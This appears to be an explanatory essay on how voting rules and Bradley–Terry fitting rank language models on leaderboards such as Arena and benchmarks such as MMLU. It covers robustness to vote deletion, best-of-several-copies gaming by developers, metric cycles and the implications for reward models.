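*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) applies a harsher test to the lists. It calls the top k places robust at level α if deleting a share α of the votes can never change which models hold them. There are too many possible deletions to try them all, so the method takes pairs of models, one inside the top k and one outside, and checks whether some small deletion could swap them. As the title indicates, deleting a handful of votes can be enough to change the top rankings.

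The September figures help explain why. If Fable 5's opponents were about as strong as it was, deleting one of its wins would lower its score by about 0.013 points, so deleting about 160 wins, or 0.6% of its votes, would erase its two-point lead. Erasing a smaller lead would take fewer deletions. Random error would rarely remove only one model's wins, so the test describes a worst case. That case matters if someone can add or remove votes on purpose.

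Developers can also benefit from chance by privately testing the same model more than once and publishing only the best score. For *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), researchers submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so chance could explain the gap.

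More votes reduce this advantage but do not remove it. With a margin of ±5, publishing the better of two identical copies adds about 1.4 points on average, and publishing the best of ten adds about 3.9. In late November, the models in seventh to tenth place were within two points of each other.

*Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) simulates the effect of adding one copy of a model, using Arena's scores as the models' true quality. The gain varies widely between models and is largest where many scores are close together. Under YRWR, a proposed replacement for Arena's method, the average gain is about zero, though a few models still rise by up to two places.

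Developers routinely enter several versions of a model, which gives them several chances at a high ranking even without secret copies. In mid-November, IT之家 counted five Anthropic models in the top eight, all within six points.

### Benchmarks as voters

A benchmark usually contains many tasks, and may measure speed or cost as well as accuracy. Averaging the raw results requires a common scale, and one unusual task can dominate the average. An alternative is to treat each task or metric as a voter that ranks the models. Many benchmarks do this by publishing a mean win rate, the average share of other models that a model beats. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) points out that ranking models by mean win rate gives the same order as the Borda count.

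It therefore has Borda's weakness. Gordienko and colleagues took results on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and ranked the 15 most accurate models in each subject by accuracy, running time and answer length. In 44 subjects, adding one more model could reverse the order of two models already on the list. In world history, for example, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5 until the researchers added Llama 2. Llama 2 was the least accurate model, but it was faster than Claude 3 Opus and slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude 3 Opus down a place on speed without affecting GPT-3.5.

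Kemeny's rule can be used for short lists, but leaderboards can contain hundreds of models, many of them closely matched, which can make an exact search for the best ranking very slow. Arena also adds new models every few days, and each addition could require another search. Fitting Bradley–Terry scores is much easier because the problem is smooth and has no false minima. It also gives margins of error, which a ranking alone does not.

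### Comparisons of the rules

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, tested which rule best reproduces human rankings when models judge each other. Six models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered each question, and then each ranked all six answers, including its own, without being told who wrote them. The researchers combined the six rankings for each question under several rules and compared the results with Arena's order of the models. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no relation:

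| Method | Median Pearson correlation | Mean Kendall correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kemeny | 0.571 | 0.362 |
| Dodgson (fewest swaps needed to become the Condorcet winner) | 0.543 | 0.370 |
| Borda | 0.514 | 0.348 |
| Copeland | 0.514 | 0.322 |
| Best single judge | 0.371 | 0.291 |
| Repeated elimination | −0.143 | −0.237 |

Gao and colleagues recommend Kemeny, which did best on the first measure and slightly worse than Dodgson on the second. The table gives good evidence for combining several judges, but little for choosing Kemeny over Borda or Dodgson. The paper's average ranks imply that the test used only 48 questions, so each Kendall figure has a standard error of about 0.05. The negative result for elimination is odd, since the same votes gave positive results under every other rule. It may come from a calculation mistake, such as reading the order of elimination backwards.

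The researchers also averaged the Kemeny rankings over all questions into one overall order, which amounts to using Borda for the final step. On the science benchmark GPQA, this order had a Pearson correlation of 0.91 with Arena's, compared with 0.31 for an order based on accuracy. On MMLU, the accuracy order did slightly better, with a correlation of 0.93 compared with 0.92. Arena's order is a Bradley–Terry ranking, so the study measures agreement with another aggregation rule, not with each person's preferences.

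*Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (Hariri, Hinczewski and colleagues, 2026) compared 72 ranking methods on problems with right answers. Twenty models attempted 30 questions from each of four mathematics competitions, 80 times per question. With all the data, the methods' average Kendall correlation with the ranking by accuracy was 0.93 to 0.95, so a typical method reversed about six of the 190 pairs of models. Between 19 and 34 methods, depending on the competition, matched the accuracy ranking exactly. A few voting rules, including versions of maximin, differed from it most.

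The number of attempts mattered more than the choice among most methods. With one attempt per question, even the best method reversed roughly 13 to 21 pairs compared with the full accuracy ranking.

Part of this agreement follows from the arithmetic. Suppose every model answers every question once, and each question counts as a vote for any model that solved it over any model that did not. The margin between two models is then the difference in how many questions they solved. Majorities therefore follow accuracy and cannot form a cycle, so Borda, Copeland and Kemeny must all give the accuracy ranking, apart from ties. This is not guaranteed with human votes, so the study gives little evidence of how far the rules would agree on those.

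Bradley–Terry can still rank models differently from accuracy, however much data there is. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, A alone solves 41, B and C but not A solve 39, and A and B but not C solve the other 20. Accuracy ranks A first, with 61 questions solved, followed by B with 59 and C with 39. If the fit ignores questions that both models in a pair solve or both fail, A beats B by 41–39 and C by 61–39, but B beats C by 20–0. Bradley–Terry then puts B first because B never loses to C. The rankings differ because Bradley–Terry depends on which models succeed on the same questions, as well as on how often each model succeeds.

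*Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the choice of voters can affect whether rules agree. Four models classified 253 answers by Japanese companies to investors' questions on a scale from firm refusal to firm commitment. The researchers varied the instructions, the randomness of the models' output and the metric, and treated each combination as a voter. With five metrics there were 75 voters, and Bradley–Terry put the bottom two models in the opposite order from Borda and ranked pairs.

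All three rules agreed once the researchers removed two uninformative metrics, leaving 45 voters. One of these metrics gave credit for near misses, so a model that always guessed the most common label would have scored 91%. The other measured accuracy on each model's worst category, and the rarest category had only two examples. The researchers fixed their criteria for removing metrics before comparing the rankings, which makes the agreement more convincing.

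### Cycles between models

Metrics can disagree in the same way as people. Gordienko and colleagues give this example from MMLU's formal logic questions:

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (65%) | Qwen1.5 (49%) | GPT-3.5 (40%) |
| Running time | Qwen1.5 (0.32 s) | GPT-3.5 (0.41 s) | GPT-4 (0.49 s) |
| Answer length | GPT-3.5 (1.00 bytes) | GPT-4 (1.17 bytes) | Qwen1.5 (2.00 bytes) |

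Two of the three metrics rank GPT-4 above Qwen1.5, two rank Qwen1.5 above GPT-3.5, and two rank GPT-3.5 above GPT-4, which forms a cycle. The researchers found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. Chang and colleagues found no cycles among their 45 voters, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 won a majority against each of the other models.

These results are compatible because the first study had far more chances to find a cycle. It searched every set of three of its six metrics with every set of three models that had complete results. With 22 models, that is up to 30,800 combinations per subject, and a subject counted if any of them produced a cycle. Chang and colleagues' four models form only four sets of three. In another part of *Beyond Arrow*, only 1.7% of profiles with three models and three metrics failed to give a ranking. At that rate, the chance of a cycle in any of the four sets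 would be less than 7%. Chang and colleagues' voters were also variations of one test, and one model was clearly ahead, which made cycles less likely still.

Neither study shows how often people's preferences form cycles. In the formal logic example, answer length counts as much as accuracy, and being a fraction of a second faster can cancel a 25-point lead in accuracy. A person choosing a model would weigh those differences and could easily settle on a clear order.

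### When majority voting gives a ranking

Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible profile. Gordienko and colleagues drop that requirement. Using earlier results by Duncan Black and Ken-ichi Inada, they show that majority voting meets all of Arrow's other conditions if the metrics' rankings fit one of three patterns:

- **Single-peaked.** One line of models fits every metric's ranking, and the number of metrics is odd.
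- **Group-separable.** Any set of three or more models splits into two groups so that every metric ranks one group entirely above the other. Metrics may disagree about which group is better. Again, their number must be odd.
- **Nearly identical.** No two metrics disagree on more than one pair of models.

Whether this helps depends on the data, so anyone using the result has to check the condition for each set of models and metrics. With three versions of accuracy, 99.98% of the MMLU profiles were single-peaked, and majority voting always gave a ranking. With one version of accuracy plus running time and answer length, 40% were single-peaked, and majority voting gave a ranking for 81%. The condition therefore holds most often when the metrics measure almost the same thing and there is the least disagreement to resolve.

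The guarantee also covers only one subject at a time. Majority voting may give a clear ranking for each of the 57 subjects, but those rankings can conflict, and combining them raises Arrow's problem again. Gordienko and colleagues combine them with a method similar to taking a median, but their theorems do not cover this step.

Majority voting can work even when none of the patterns fits. On the OpenML benchmark, which compares seven older machine-learning methods on accuracy and speed, only four of 80 datasets fitted a pattern, but majority voting produced a complete ranking on 40 and a Condorcet winner on 61. Gordienko and colleagues therefore suggest checking for a complete ranking first, then for a Condorcet winner. If there is neither, they recommend shortlisting the smallest group of models that each beat every model outside the group. The user can then choose from the shortlist by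 whatever matters most, such as accuracy.

### Published orders and training scores

A leaderboard's publisher can leave a disagreement unresolved by reporting ties, a shortlist, or separate lists for accuracy and speed, but a reward model has to give every response a number. Training then pushes the language model towards the responses that score highest, so the gaps between scores and any errors on unusual responses affect its behaviour. The Copeland and Kemeny methods can produce a useful leaderboard, but they don't determine how large those gaps should be.

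Swapping two nearly tied models on a leaderboard can change the headlines, but it matters little to someone choosing between them. On Arena's November scores, the first model's advantage over the second was about one percentage point in votes. In training, a similarly narrow lead can determine most of a model's answers, as B's one-point Borda lead did under strong training.

A leaderboard can have similar effects when software uses its votes to choose between models. In February 2026, Arena released Max, a system that uses votes from Arena's users to estimate which model is most capable of handling each prompt, then sends the prompt to that model. If Max always chose the model with the highest score for a type of prompt, a one-point lead could send every prompt of that type to the same model.
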